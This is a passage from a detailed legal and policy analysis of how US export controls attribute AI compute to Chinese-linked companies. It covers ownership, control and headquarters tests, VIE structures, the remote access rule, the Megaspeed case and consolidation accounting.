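If the government listed V instead, the Affiliates Rule would cover T but nothing above V. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the rule extends to companies a listed company owns, but not to its owners. The restrictions would not apply to A, which owns 60 percent of V, or to L, so S could buy its chips without the licence that V would need. BIS advises caution with the parents of listed companies, but a share register would not show L as V's parent.

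The government could reach the whole group by listing both L and V. An interagency committee can list a foreign company, whatever its ownership, if the committee has good reason to believe the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Listing works for companies the government already knows about and has evidence against, but a compute threshold has to work for customers no official has looked at before, most of which have done nothing wrong.

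### Counting votes instead of shares

Suppose the test counts votes instead. A has 52 percent of the votes in L and, according to the share register, 60 percent of the votes in V. Under this test, both companies belong to A, and so do S and T. The provider therefore counts one customer with 15,840,000 TPP and checks it closely, which closes the gap.

There is a precedent for adding a voting test to an ownership test. According to Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, OFAC's 2017 amendment to its sanctions on Russian oil projects included the phrase "ownership of a majority of the voting interests" alongside a 33 percent ownership threshold. OFAC also kept its ordinary 50 percent rule.

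But the test works here only because the same person has a majority of the votes in both L and V, and A could easily change that. If A transferred 11 percent of V's shares to B, A would have 49 percent and B 51 percent. B has no votes in L, so the provider would again count two customers. A would lose almost nothing by the transfer, because the contracts have already taken away the votes and profits attached to those shares. Nominees who are ordinary employees, like the executives who hold the shares in GDS's structure, might never have a majority of the votes in the listed parent.

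A better test would count votes by who has the right to cast them. A and B have both signed voting proxies, so W's representative can cast all the votes in V. L owns W, so the test would attribute V and T to L, along with S. This gives the right total even if the shares move to new nominees, as long as each new nominee signs a proxy.

The drawback is that the provider has to obtain the proxies, which are private contracts, and decide whether they are valid. A provider that reads contracts to find out who can appoint the directors is applying a control test, even if the result is still expressed as a percentage. The phrase in OFAC's Russian sanctions might not cover votes held by proxy, since the holder can cast them without owning them.

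### Pledges and options as ownership

W also arguably owns V already in the relevant sense. The nominees have pledged all their shares to W, which also has a call option over them. In FAQ 9, OFAC defines property to include interests that are "present, future, or contingent". An option looks like a future interest and a pledge like a contingent one, because W can have the shares sold if a nominee breaks a promise. If OFAC blocked L, it would block W as L's subsidiary, and W would have an interest in every share of V.

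This argument is fairly convincing about the shares themselves. An American bank holding them for A would probably have to freeze them. But it doesn't follow that V is blocked, because OFAC's rule requires ownership. A mortgage lender has an interest in a house, but the borrower owns it. FAQ 401 describes indirect ownership as "ownership of shares of an entity through another entity", and W has rights over V's shares but does not yet own any.

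OFAC makes a similar distinction in FAQ 573, which concerns a blocked person who owns less than half of an American company. The company is not blocked, but it must freeze any property in which the blocked person has an interest, and it may not pay that person dividends.

Recent practice gives the argument some support. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes a December 2025 settlement in which OFAC treated continuing control over a trust's decisions as a sign of a property interest. Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance on “sham transactions” erodes the Fifty Percent Rule for ownership* (2026) describes a weakening line between ownership and control. The argument is weaker under the Affiliates Rule because BIS has said that its requirements do not focus on property, so an exporter could hardly use OFAC's broad definition of property to conclude that L owns V for export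 purposes.

A new rule on compute could close the gap by treating pledged shares, or shares under option, as owned. W would then own all of V, and the provider would count S and T together under L.

Pledges seem a poor basis for treating companies as one customer, because banks often take shares as security for loans. A bank that had lent to the owners of ten AI companies would be counted as one customer with all ten. Options are more promising, because few people outside a VIE structure have the right to buy an entire company at the lowest legal price. The rule could cover only options to buy at least half of a company's shares at well below their value, which would exclude most employees and ordinary investors.

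Even a rule that counted options to buy shares would need careful drafting. Where China caps foreign ownership at 50 percent, W could lawfully buy exactly half of V, just enough to meet the test. Where China bars foreign investment completely, W could not buy any shares and could only name a Chinese buyer, so a rule that counted only the shares W could lawfully buy for itself would miss those VIEs. Alibaba's newer contracts would raise another problem because they work through the VIE's capital rather than an option on the nominees' shares.

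### Zhong Lun's warning about VIEs

Zhong Lun wrote before BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, but expected something like it. The firm told clients that many companies wrongly assume a VIE puts them beyond the reach of American law. As evidence, it quoted an investment policy memorandum of February 21, 2025, in which the White House promised to review the "variable interest entity and subsidiary structures" that companies from hostile countries use to trade on American exchanges. The firm concluded that the government knows companies use VIEs to break American law, and that it will look through corporate structures to the people behind them.

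The quoted passage shows that the White House knew about VIEs and wanted officials to examine them. It cites allegations of fraud and the concern that these structures "limit the ownership rights and protections for United States investors", but it doesn't mention export controls or chips. A promise to review a structure also doesn't change how an ownership test applies to it. The passage may count against Zhong Lun's reading, because American investors in a company like L have weak rights over V for the same reason that V falls outside the 50 percent test: L does not own V. Seven months after the memorandum, BIS chose not to include control in the Affiliates Rule.

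Tracing ownership to the individuals behind the companies would not be enough either. In the example, tracing from T leads to A, who owns 60 percent of V, while tracing from S leads to L's shareholders, none of whom owns half. A provider that identified every individual owner would still count two customers unless it also looked at votes or contracts.

Zhong Lun is right that a VIE gives no immunity. BIS can list the VIE by name, the rules against fronts and agents apply whoever owns the shares, and an exporter that learns of the contracts may refuse to sell. A company on the Entity List that relied on its VIE to keep buying American chips would take a serious risk. But these powers all deal with restricted parties or forbidden transactions. When S and T each rent 500 H100s, neither is on a list and neither rental is illegal, so these powers would give a provider no reason to add the two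 rentals together.

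## Headquarters and ultimate-parent tests

US chip rules also require an exporter to get a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Malaysia. This test links a company to a country directly, without a 50 percent ownership threshold, and works better for most VIE structures than a test that has one. But BIS introduced it without defining "headquartered" or "ultimate parent", so for some overseas companies the result depends on how the exporter interprets those terms.

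### From the 2023 rules to the 2026 guidance

BIS's first controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company needed a licence to import them, but its Malaysian subsidiary generally did not. BIS closed that route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. Exporters still needed a licence to ship to certain countries, and they now also needed one to ship anywhere else if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is the most important of them for AI.

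Thea Kendler, then a senior BIS official, said the aim was to stop such companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to WTTL's *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes another BIS concern, that Chinese-headquartered companies would set up servers in other countries and continue training AI models there. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to these companies' licence applications, wherever the subsidiary was.

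The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most advanced chips into a new section of the regulations, as part of a worldwide licensing system. When BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

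BIS answered the exporters on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The headquarters requirement still applied at every destination outside the United States, but "bona fide" data-center operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not say who counts as a bona fide operator.

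The law firm Crowell, on its blog CM Trade Law (2026), advised exporters to respond by tracing their customers' ultimate beneficial owners. This is sensible, but it may not identify the parent company that the test concerns, because beneficial owners are people. In the example from the previous section, the beneficial owners of the Singapore company S are thousands of investors around the world, while its ultimate parent is L, the Cayman company that owns all of S.

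### How the remote access rule works

The guidance concerned companies that acquire chips. The remote access rule, in force since November 19, 2026, applies the same test to companies that rent them. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls this a "logical extension" of the existing controls.

The rule still works by controlling the supply of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center anywhere outside the United States that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. "Chinese-headquartered" here includes companies headquartered in Macau or the other listed countries, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking about it.

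A data center can also come under the rule after it has bought its chips. If its customers are Malaysian at first and it later starts supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-headquartered ones, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the rule, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

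BIS will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Chinese-headquartered buyers faced under the 2023 rules. A data center that was already over the threshold when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions".

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese-headquartered company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site supplies it with 6,336,000 TPP, about half the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12,672,000 TPP and the rule applies.

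BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which a provider often can't see. If a Chinese shopping company rents 900 H100s and says that 600 run recommendations, the provider may have to rely on that claim. Excluding those 600 would reduce the company's total from 14,256,000 TPP to 4,752,000.

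BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. This duty applies equally to ownership and control, whereas the Affiliates Rule treated control only as a warning sign.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The headquarters and ultimate-parent tests can therefore lift a restriction as well as impose one.

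### One total for the data center or one for each customer

The 12,000,000 TPP could be a single total for all of a data center's Chinese-headquartered customers or a separate allowance for each. BIS's explanation of the rule includes wording that supports each reading, referring to computing power supplied "to or for an entity" headquartered in a listed country and to significant volumes of compute supplied "to companies" headquartered there. Wiley Rein's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural.

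The threshold seems better read as a single total across customers than as a separate limit for each. BIS's summary describes the rule's targets as data centers that supply significant volumes to "companies", and Morrison Foerster ties the threshold to the data center or linked group of data centers. The firm also suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest, which makes most sense if those customers share a total. The singular "an entity" is only weak evidence for separate limits, since legal drafters often use it to mean "any entity". This reading is an inference. BIS could clarify the point, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

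If the threshold applies to a single total, it mostly doesn't matter how customers within one data center are grouped. Suppose S and T, the two companies under common management in the earlier example, both count as Chinese-headquartered and use the same data center. Their combined 15,840,000 TPP is over the threshold, so the rule applies even if nobody has noticed that they are connected. If each customer had a separate allowance, the operator would need to recognize S and T as one customer for the rule to apply.

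The drawback of a single total is that small customers matter too. Nineteen unrelated Chinese start-ups with 40 H100s each would take a data center over the line:

19 × 40 × 15,840 = 12,038,400 TPP

The operator would need to know where all nineteen customers have their headquarters. Egan and Heim wanted full checks only for a handful of very large customers, but an operator that checked only those would find nothing here.

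Neither reading adds up compute across data centers that aren't linked. A group could rent 700 H100s in each of three unconnected data centers, for a total of 33,264,000 TPP. If those data centers had no other Chinese-headquartered customers, none of them would exceed the threshold. Catching this would require a rule that groups customers as well as buildings. BIS has written such a rule before, in the terms for pre-approved data-center operators described in the first section, which count an entity's chips together with those of its parents and subsidiaries.

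### What "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" could mean

The meaning of these terms matters because the rule depends so heavily on the country question. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* notes that the export regulations did not define "headquartered in" and that the 2023 rules did not add a definition, although BIS asked for comments on the point. BIS then used both terms, without defining them, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the 2023 rules, the May 2026 guidance and its introduction to the remote access rule.

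A definition is possible, since the Department of the Treasury added one for a similar term, "principal place of business", to its foreign investment rules in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). The Treasury also helped write the remote access rule.

"Headquartered" might refer to where a company is incorporated or to where its leaders work and make the main decisions. "Ultimate parent" might mean the company found by following majority shareholdings upward, or the one found by following the power to direct decisions, through contracts as well as shares. An exporter needs to know what both terms mean because it has to identify the parent and then determine where it is headquartered.

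The much stronger reading of "headquartered" is that it refers to where a company is managed, not where it is incorporated. That is the word's normal meaning, and a test based on incorporation would defeat the purpose Kendler described, since many large Chinese technology groups have a Cayman Islands company at the top. BIS's 2023 answers also point this way. One concerns a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S.", and BIS answered without objecting to that description, which implies that a company can be located in one country and headquartered in another.

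"Ultimate parent" is harder to define. In everyday business use, a parent is usually a company that holds most of another's shares, but accountants and regulators often include companies that have control without shares. Rosenbaum and Levitt advise exporters to investigate "corporate structure", which could mean share ownership alone or also include other forms of control.

### The readings applied to three companies

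L and V come from the earlier example. L is the listed Cayman parent, whose managers run it from Beijing, and V is the Chinese VIE. The third company, N, is registered in Singapore, and its only registered shareholder is a group employee who lives there. This employee has signed contracts that give N's votes and profits to W, L's subsidiary in China, just as V's nominee shareholders have done with V's.

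The table gives the result of each reading. The first two result columns are based only on the company itself, and the last two on its ultimate parent's place of management.

| Company | Place of incorporation | Place of management | Top of the share chain | Top of the control chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, Cayman listed parent | Cayman Islands: not caught | Beijing: caught | L itself: caught | L itself: caught |
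| V, Chinese VIE | China: caught | China: caught | V itself: caught | L: caught |
| N, Singapore company with a nominee | Singapore: not caught | Singapore or Beijing, depending on who really decides | N itself: same uncertainty | L: caught |

L falls outside the rule only if "headquartered" means incorporated. Its founder, A, holds 52 percent of the votes, but the rule refers to a parent company and A is a person, so both chains end at L. If A held those votes through a personal holding company, that company might become the ultimate parent under the control reading, but it would still be run from Beijing if A managed it there.

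V is caught in every column, and no parent test is needed. V is a Chinese company with its management in China, which satisfies the first half of the test. If V buys chips for a data center in China, the shipment needs a licence because of its destination. If V rents chips in Malaysia, the data center is supplying a company headquartered in China. The contracts with W don't change either result.

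The test also covers T, V's Malaysian subsidiary in the earlier example. V owns all of T, and V's shareholders are individuals, so V is the company at the top of T's share chain. T therefore has an ultimate parent in China, and an exporter can discover this without seeing the VIE contracts. The test covers S as well, because L owns it and runs its business from Beijing.

The headquarters test is considerably better than the ownership test, which assigned S to the Cayman Islands and T to China and counted two customers below the threshold. The headquarters test assigns both to China and, with a single total for each data center, adds their chips together. However, it does not establish that S and T belong to the same group.

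### Overseas companies with a contract or a nominee

The remaining gap concerns companies like N, which are outside China and have no shareholding that leads back to China. N's share register would list a Singapore resident as its owner. If N also had a Singapore office, a local director and local staff, the exporter would have little reason to think that N's headquarters were elsewhere.

A place-of-management test could still cover N if "management" means the people who make the decisions. If N's director signs whatever is sent from Beijing, N's headquarters are arguably in Beijing. But an exporter would need evidence of those instructions, and many ordinary subsidiaries also have local managers who follow orders from abroad. The facts can also change quickly. *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese firms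 opening offices in Singapore partly to reduce their exposure to US-China tensions, a practice nicknamed "Singapore-washing". A founder who moves to Singapore with a few senior colleagues, while most of the engineers stay in China, may or may not have moved the headquarters.

The remote access rule narrows this gap because it covers "direct or indirect access" to compute, and compute supplied "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If N rents 800 H100s and lets L's engineers in Beijing use them, N's nationality doesn't matter, because the data center is indirectly supplying L. The difficult case is when N's own staff in Singapore use the chips to train models, while L's management chooses the projects and receives the profits.

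In that case, it matters whether the "ownership or control" that the operator must investigate also determines who the ultimate parent is. One can reasonably argue that it does, because BIS describes the investigation as part of complying with the new export control, and it would be odd to require a data center to look for control that could never affect the result. On this view, once the operator learns of the contracts between N and W, it must treat L as N's ultimate parent.

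The opposing argument is that the duty is deliberately wider than the test. The duty covers any ownership by persons in China, however small, yet a Chinese investor with 2 percent of a company is not its parent. So BIS must want operators to collect some facts that don't determine the test's outcome by themselves. A small Chinese stake or an unusual contract might just prompt the operator to find out who will use the chips.

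The control reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the second argument is strong enough that a careful lawyer could advise either way. Most operators would probably treat N as Chinese if they saw the contracts, since refusing a customer is safer than defending a fine legal distinction to BIS. But they are less likely to see the contracts, which are private and, unlike a listed company's VIE contracts, might not appear in any annual report.

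BIS could remove much of the uncertainty by stating that an ultimate parent includes a company that controls another by contract or through a nominee. It would then need to define control, as US investment rules do. An operator that found a hidden contract would then know how to apply the ultimate-parent test, though the change wouldn't make such contracts easier to find.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, is a useful real case because its ownership, funding and largest known customer suggest different ways to attribute its compute. US and Singapore authorities are investigating it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of November 25, 2026, AsiaOne reported that no authority had found that it broke the rules.

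Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, controlled it until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, a company registered in Singapore. Megaspeed has three subsidiaries in Malaysia and one each in Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States. If "headquartered" meant incorporated, Megaspeed and Swiftdata would both count as Singaporean. The other readings depend on who runs the two companies and who ultimately controls Swiftdata, which can't be determined from where Swiftdata is registered.

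Much of the money came from a customer, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about US$4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity and received security over some of their assets in return. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records of one such arrangement. In June 2024, Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged specified computer and network equipment and intellectual property to Apex. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026.

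Reuters later reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. The records include US$13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. One entry is a refundable deposit of US$2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and another is a US$1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both come to about US$3.45 million per system. If the systems were similar, the deposit was about as large as the full price, and Alibaba's subsidiary was in effect financing the machines it would rent.

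Even so, the reported arrangements don't make Alibaba the parent of Megaspeed. The share chain doesn't connect them. On the control chain, a pledge normally gives a creditor rights only if the debtor defaults. W's power over V in the earlier example came mainly from the voting proxies, and the reports describe nothing similar at Megaspeed. A customer that has paid billions in advance may have a lot of influence, but a person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry. A test that treated them as control would assign many independent data centers to their largest tenants.

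Alibaba's position as a customer is much clearer. Apex is an ordinary subsidiary, so following its shares leads to Alibaba, and a data center can treat it as Chinese-headquartered without reading any VIE contracts. The amounts are also far above the new threshold. Suppose each of the 440 systems contained only eight chips, no faster than an H100, which is probably a large underestimate at that price:

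440 × 8 × 15,840 = 55,756,800 TPP

That is more than four and a half times the threshold, if all the systems were in one data center or in linked ones. Under the remote access rule, the data center would now need a licence to supply the systems to Apex.

When the parties made these agreements, BIS did not yet treat renting compute as an export, but exporters already needed a licence for chips that were "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. It is debatable whether that requirement covered chips that Megaspeed would own and Apex would rent. Morrison Foerster says that the November rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely.

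The records also do not identify the final users. They do not show any hardware reaching China or whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely. Apex could have rented the capacity for Alibaba's own models or for Alibaba's cloud customers, who might come from anywhere. In either case, a headquarters test that correctly identifies Apex would attribute all of this compute to China.

On November 23, 2026, the US government added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and Megaspeed's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diverting advanced computing equipment to unauthorized users. That judgment about risk did not require the government to decide who Megaspeed's ultimate parent was. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Because the Affiliates Rule is suspended,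 listing Megaspeed did not automatically extend the restrictions to its subsidiaries in Indonesia and Australia.

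## Control in accounting: who must consolidate whom

Listed companies already use a control test that covers contracts as well as shares to decide which other companies' figures belong in their own accounts. An auditor checks the result every year. A listed Chinese group with a VIE usually reports the result in a public filing, so a cloud provider could rely on that filing without reading the contracts itself.

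In consolidation, a parent company adds the revenue, assets and debts of the companies it controls to its own, as if they were one business, and cancels out whatever they owe or sell to each other. If a parent owes a bank $10 million and its subsidiary owes the bank another $90 million, the consolidated accounts show debts of $100 million. An investor who saw only the parent's own debts would miss the subsidiary's $90 million.

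### Why accountants stopped relying on votes alone

For a long time, a US company generally consolidated another company if it held a majority of the votes. This rule still works for most companies, because whoever holds most of the votes can choose the directors. But lawyers can design an entity in which voters have no say over anything important.

Suppose a company wants a $100 million power plant without showing the debt on its balance sheet. It sets up a separate entity, which borrows $97 million and raises the other $3 million by selling all its voting shares to an outside investor. The company guarantees the loan, operates the plant and takes nearly all the profit. Under 1990s accounting practice, outside equity of 3 percent could be enough to keep the plant and its debt off the company's balance sheet.

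In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies began separating an entity's voting rights from its economic risks and rewards to avoid consolidating it, according to a history by the accounting firm Deloitte. Enron, a Texas energy company, kept large debts in such entities before it went bankrupt in December 2001. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, responded in 2003 with a new test for who must consolidate an entity. The test, which FASB has amended several times, is now part of ASC 810, the consolidation section of the US accounting code.

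The outside investor in the power plant is much like the nominee shareholder of a Chinese VIE, since both are registered owners with little power and little claim on the profits. Chinese VIEs got their name from American accounting because of this similarity, although most VIEs in the accounting sense have no connection to China.

### The US test, step by step

A guide by another accounting firm, EY (2024), divides the test into five steps. The first two deal with exceptions, such as employee benefit plans and many investment funds, which follow other rules.

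A company that isn't exempt then checks whether it has a variable interest in the entity, a stake that gains or loses value as the entity does well or badly. Shares usually count, as do many loans and guarantees, but a normal fee for services doesn't. Deloitte's *4.4 Decision-Maker or Service-Provider Fees* lists three conditions for disregarding a fee: the fee must be commensurate with the work, it must be at market rates, and the supplier must have no other interest in the entity. For example, a contractor who operates the power plant for an ordinary fee has no variable interest in it, but a contractor who takes all the plant's profit has one.

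The next step is to decide whether the entity is an accounting VIE. It is one if its shareholders have invested too little of their own money for it to operate without other support. It is also one if the shareholders as a group lack any one of three things, which the accounting firm PwC quotes from the code: the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's performance, the obligation to absorb its expected losses, and the right to its residual returns, or what is left after everyone else has been paid. If the entity is not an accounting VIE, the company goes back to counting votes to decide whether to consolidate it.

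The last step identifies the primary beneficiary, which must consolidate the entity. FASB (2015) set two conditions, and a company must meet both:

- It has the power to direct the activities that "most significantly impact" the entity's economic performance.
- It has an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

In the example, the company that guaranteed the loan, directs the plant and takes the profit meets both conditions, although it owns no shares. FASB confirmed that a lender or guarantor can be a primary beneficiary. The bank that lent $97 million does not meet both conditions because it does not run the plant, though it could lose a lot of money. A hired operator on an ordinary fee might run the plant but would gain or lose little.

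The code gives no percentage for either condition, so the company has to judge which activities matter most, who directs them, and how large a loss or gain could be. This makes the test harder to evade than a 3 percent rule, but competent accountants can reach different answers.

### The international test

Most countries outside the United States use International Financial Reporting Standards, and many companies listed in Hong Kong do too. The relevant standard, IFRS 10, applies a single test to all entities, whether or not their votes mean anything. One company controls another if it has all three of these:

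1. power over the other company, through rights that let it direct the activities that most affect returns;
2. exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement;
3. the ability to use its power to affect those returns.

The third element separates owners from agents. A fund manager may direct a fund and earn a fee that varies with its performance, but a manager that acts mainly for the investors is their agent and does not consolidate the fund. The US code gets a similar result mainly through its rules on fees.

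IFRS 10 also recognizes control by a large minority shareholder. In one of its examples, an investor has 48 percent of the votes and thousands of other shareholders have no more than 1 percent each. The investor has power because the others would be very unlikely to unite against it. Where voting rights determine control, US rules would generally require a majority. The same group could therefore include different companies under the two standards, and a compute rule based on consolidation would have to allow both standards or specify one.

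For Chinese VIEs, the choice between US and international accounting rules usually makes little difference. Alibaba reports under US rules and Tencent under international ones, and both consolidate their VIEs.

### The test applied to L and V

In the earlier example, the listed parent L controls the Chinese VIE V through its subsidiary W's contracts with V and V's nominees, A and B. These contracts matter to the US test in different ways.

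| Contract | What it contributes to the test |
|---|---|
| Loan | The nominees bought their shares with W's money. US rules do not count such money as the shareholders' own equity at risk, so V has little or none. If V fails, W may not get its money back. |
| Voting proxy | W can choose V's directors, so it has the power that A and B would normally have. |
| Exclusive services agreement | W's fee takes almost all of V's profit, far more than a market fee would. The fee is therefore a variable interest and a right to significant benefits. |
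| Call option | W can buy the shares at the lowest legal price, so A and B would not gain if V became more valuable. |
| Share pledge | W gains rights over the shares only if a nominee breaks a promise. The pledge protects the other contracts but gives W little power by itself. |
| Spousal consent | It has no direct effect on the test but makes it less likely that the shares will pass to someone outside the arrangement. |

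V is an accounting VIE on two grounds. Its shareholders have almost no money of their own at risk, and they have signed away both their power over V and its residual returns. W is the primary beneficiary because the proxies give it power over V and because the fee and the loan give it most of its economic exposure. L owns all of W and so consolidates it, which brings V and V's Malaysian subsidiary, T, into L's accounts.

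The result depends most on the proxy. Without it, W would still have a large financial interest in V but might not be able to direct V. W could probably do without the services agreement, since the call option would still let it capture profits that built up in V.

L's accounts already include its Singapore subsidiary, S. A provider that treats all the companies in one set of consolidated accounts as one customer would therefore add the chips of S and T together and find that the group exceeds the threshold, which the ownership test failed to show. Replacing the nominees would not change the result, as long as the new ones signed the same contracts.

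L would consolidate N, the Singapore company whose only shareholder is an employee of the group, for the same reasons. If BIS defined an ultimate parent as the company at the top of the consolidated accounts, N's ultimate parent would be L, and an operator would no longer have to decide whether control by contract counts.

L also has good reason to be open about V, because if it didn't consolidate V, its accounts would leave out V's revenue and the business would look smaller to investors. A Chinese group that has listed abroad to raise money therefore wants to consolidate its VIE, and auditors and regulators are more likely to worry that it has claimed too much control than too little.

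### The SEC's 2021 letter

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, worried that investors misunderstood what they were buying. Its staff had already noted in *Disclosure Considerations for China-Based Issuers* that a listed parent can generally consolidate the Chinese company, but that whether the parent has legal control depends on Chinese law. The SEC's *Sample Letter to China-Based Companies* (2021) then set out comments that the staff might send to individual companies. The comments have no legal force, but a company normally has to satisfy the staff before it can sell new shares in the United States.

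Where VIEs are a material part of the accounts, the staff asked for a schedule that divides the group's figures into four parts. In the example, these would be:

| Part of the schedule | Companies in the example |
|---|---|
| Parent company | L |
| VIEs and their subsidiaries | V and T |
| WFOEs that are primary beneficiaries of the VIEs | W |
| Other consolidated entities | S |

The schedule must cover the same dates and periods as the audited accounts and show major items such as revenue, as well as the amounts the four parts owe each other before the accountants cancel them out. The staff wanted investors to see what the group holds and does outside the VIE.

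The letter also restricts how companies describe control. A company should not imply that its contracts are equivalent to owning shares in the VIE. It should limit any mention of control or benefits to "a clear description of the conditions you have satisfied for consolidation" under US rules, and add that the company is the primary beneficiary "for accounting purposes". It should not use "we" or "our" to describe what the VIE does.

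These limits protect investors who might otherwise think they own part of V, and they don't mean that W can't direct V. But they could make a compute rule harder to apply if it used the word "control" without defining it. L could cite its own annual report, drafted to meet the SEC's wishes, to argue that it consolidates V only for accounting purposes. A rule that treated all companies in the same consolidated accounts as one group would leave less room for this argument.

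### What a cloud provider could learn from the filings

The SEC staff also asked for a diagram early in the prospectus that shows who owns the equity in each company, along with a description of the contracts. Suppose T asks a provider for 500 H100s and does not mention L. Tracing T's shares leads only to V and its nominees, but a search for V's name in public filings should find L's annual report. The provider can then add T's chips to those of S without seeing any confidential contracts, and it can rely on L's auditor instead of judging the proxies itself.

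The cover of a foreign company's annual report to the SEC also gives the address of its principal executive offices. This address is useful evidence of the company's country, although its managers may do most of their work elsewhere.

The filings can be incomplete and out of date. A company may leave minor subsidiaries off the list in its annual report, and N or a small VIE might be among them. The provider could find T through V even if the list omitted T, but N's share register would lead only to an employee. A foreign company has four months after the end of its financial year to file, so a subsidiary created early in one year might not appear in an annual report until about sixteen months later.

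The figures are also in money, so they don't show how many chips each company uses. A provider doesn't need them to show this, because it already knows how many chips it has rented to T. A regulator who wanted to know how much compute the whole group had would learn much less from them.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Consolidation is much less useful for deciding who uses a data center. Meta, for example, is developing the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80 percent of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta would keep 20 percent. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) gives the same stakes.

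The partners agreed to fund about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes, so Meta's share is about $5.4 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Bond investors supplied much of the money. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) puts the bond at $27.3 billion, and the Straits Times article gives its term as about 24 years.

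Meta will lease all of the campus. According to Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026, the leases start in 2029 and run for an initial four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta has committed about $12.31 billion for the initial terms. If it leaves and the property is worth less than a guaranteed amount, it may also have to compensate the venture. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, and its maximum of about $28 billion declines over time.

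Meta puts the most it could lose on the venture at $45.99 billion. This includes the $2.37 billion book value of its stake, the lease payments and the maximum guarantee:

2.37 + 12.31 + 28 = $42.68 billion

The remaining $3.3 billion or so is money Meta still expects to put into the venture. Meta would incur the maximum loss only if the campus became worthless, and it does not consider any payment under the guarantee probable. Still, the maximum loss is about 1.7 times the development cost of the whole campus.

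Meta treats the venture as a VIE for accounting purposes, and Meta's potential losses from it appear easily large enough to meet the second condition of the US test. Meta does not consolidate the venture because it concluded that it does not meet the first condition, power.

That conclusion depends on which activities matter most. Deloitte's *Highlights of the 2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference* (2025) reports that Ella Karafiat, an accountant on the SEC's staff, discussed this problem at the December 2025 conference and said that an entity with a single data center is typically an accounting VIE. The activities that matter most to such an entity may include construction, leasing, operations and maintenance, and remarketing (finding new tenants or buyers).

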